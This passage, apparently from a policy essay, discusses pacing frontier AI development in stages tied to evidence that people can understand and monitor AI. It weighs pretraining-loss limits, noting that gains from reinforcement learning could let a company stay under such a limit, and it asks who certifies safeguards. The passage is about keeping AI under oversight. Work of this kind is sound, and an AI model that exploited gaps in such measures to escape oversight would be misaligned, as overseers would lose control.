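These proposals would avoid a single choice between acting and waiting by letting development continue in stages, each dependent on evidence that people could handle it. Choosing what to measure is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,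 welcomes shared measures but objects that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

It also matters who decides that the safeguards are good enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Legislation and outside evaluators would partly address this concern, if the evaluators had the knowledge and authority that the Federal Aviation Administration lacked when overseeing Boeing.

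Institutions that use AI could apply the same principle to their own work. A benefits office might hand another tenth of its claims to AI only after its staff had shown in a drill that they could take those claims back.

In the worked example, if slower progress in AI cut the yearly fall in q from 0.1 to 0.05, people could wait up to nine years for an answer instead of four and a half. But organizations can keep replacing staff with existing models, so q could continue to fall at the old rate even if no company released a better model.
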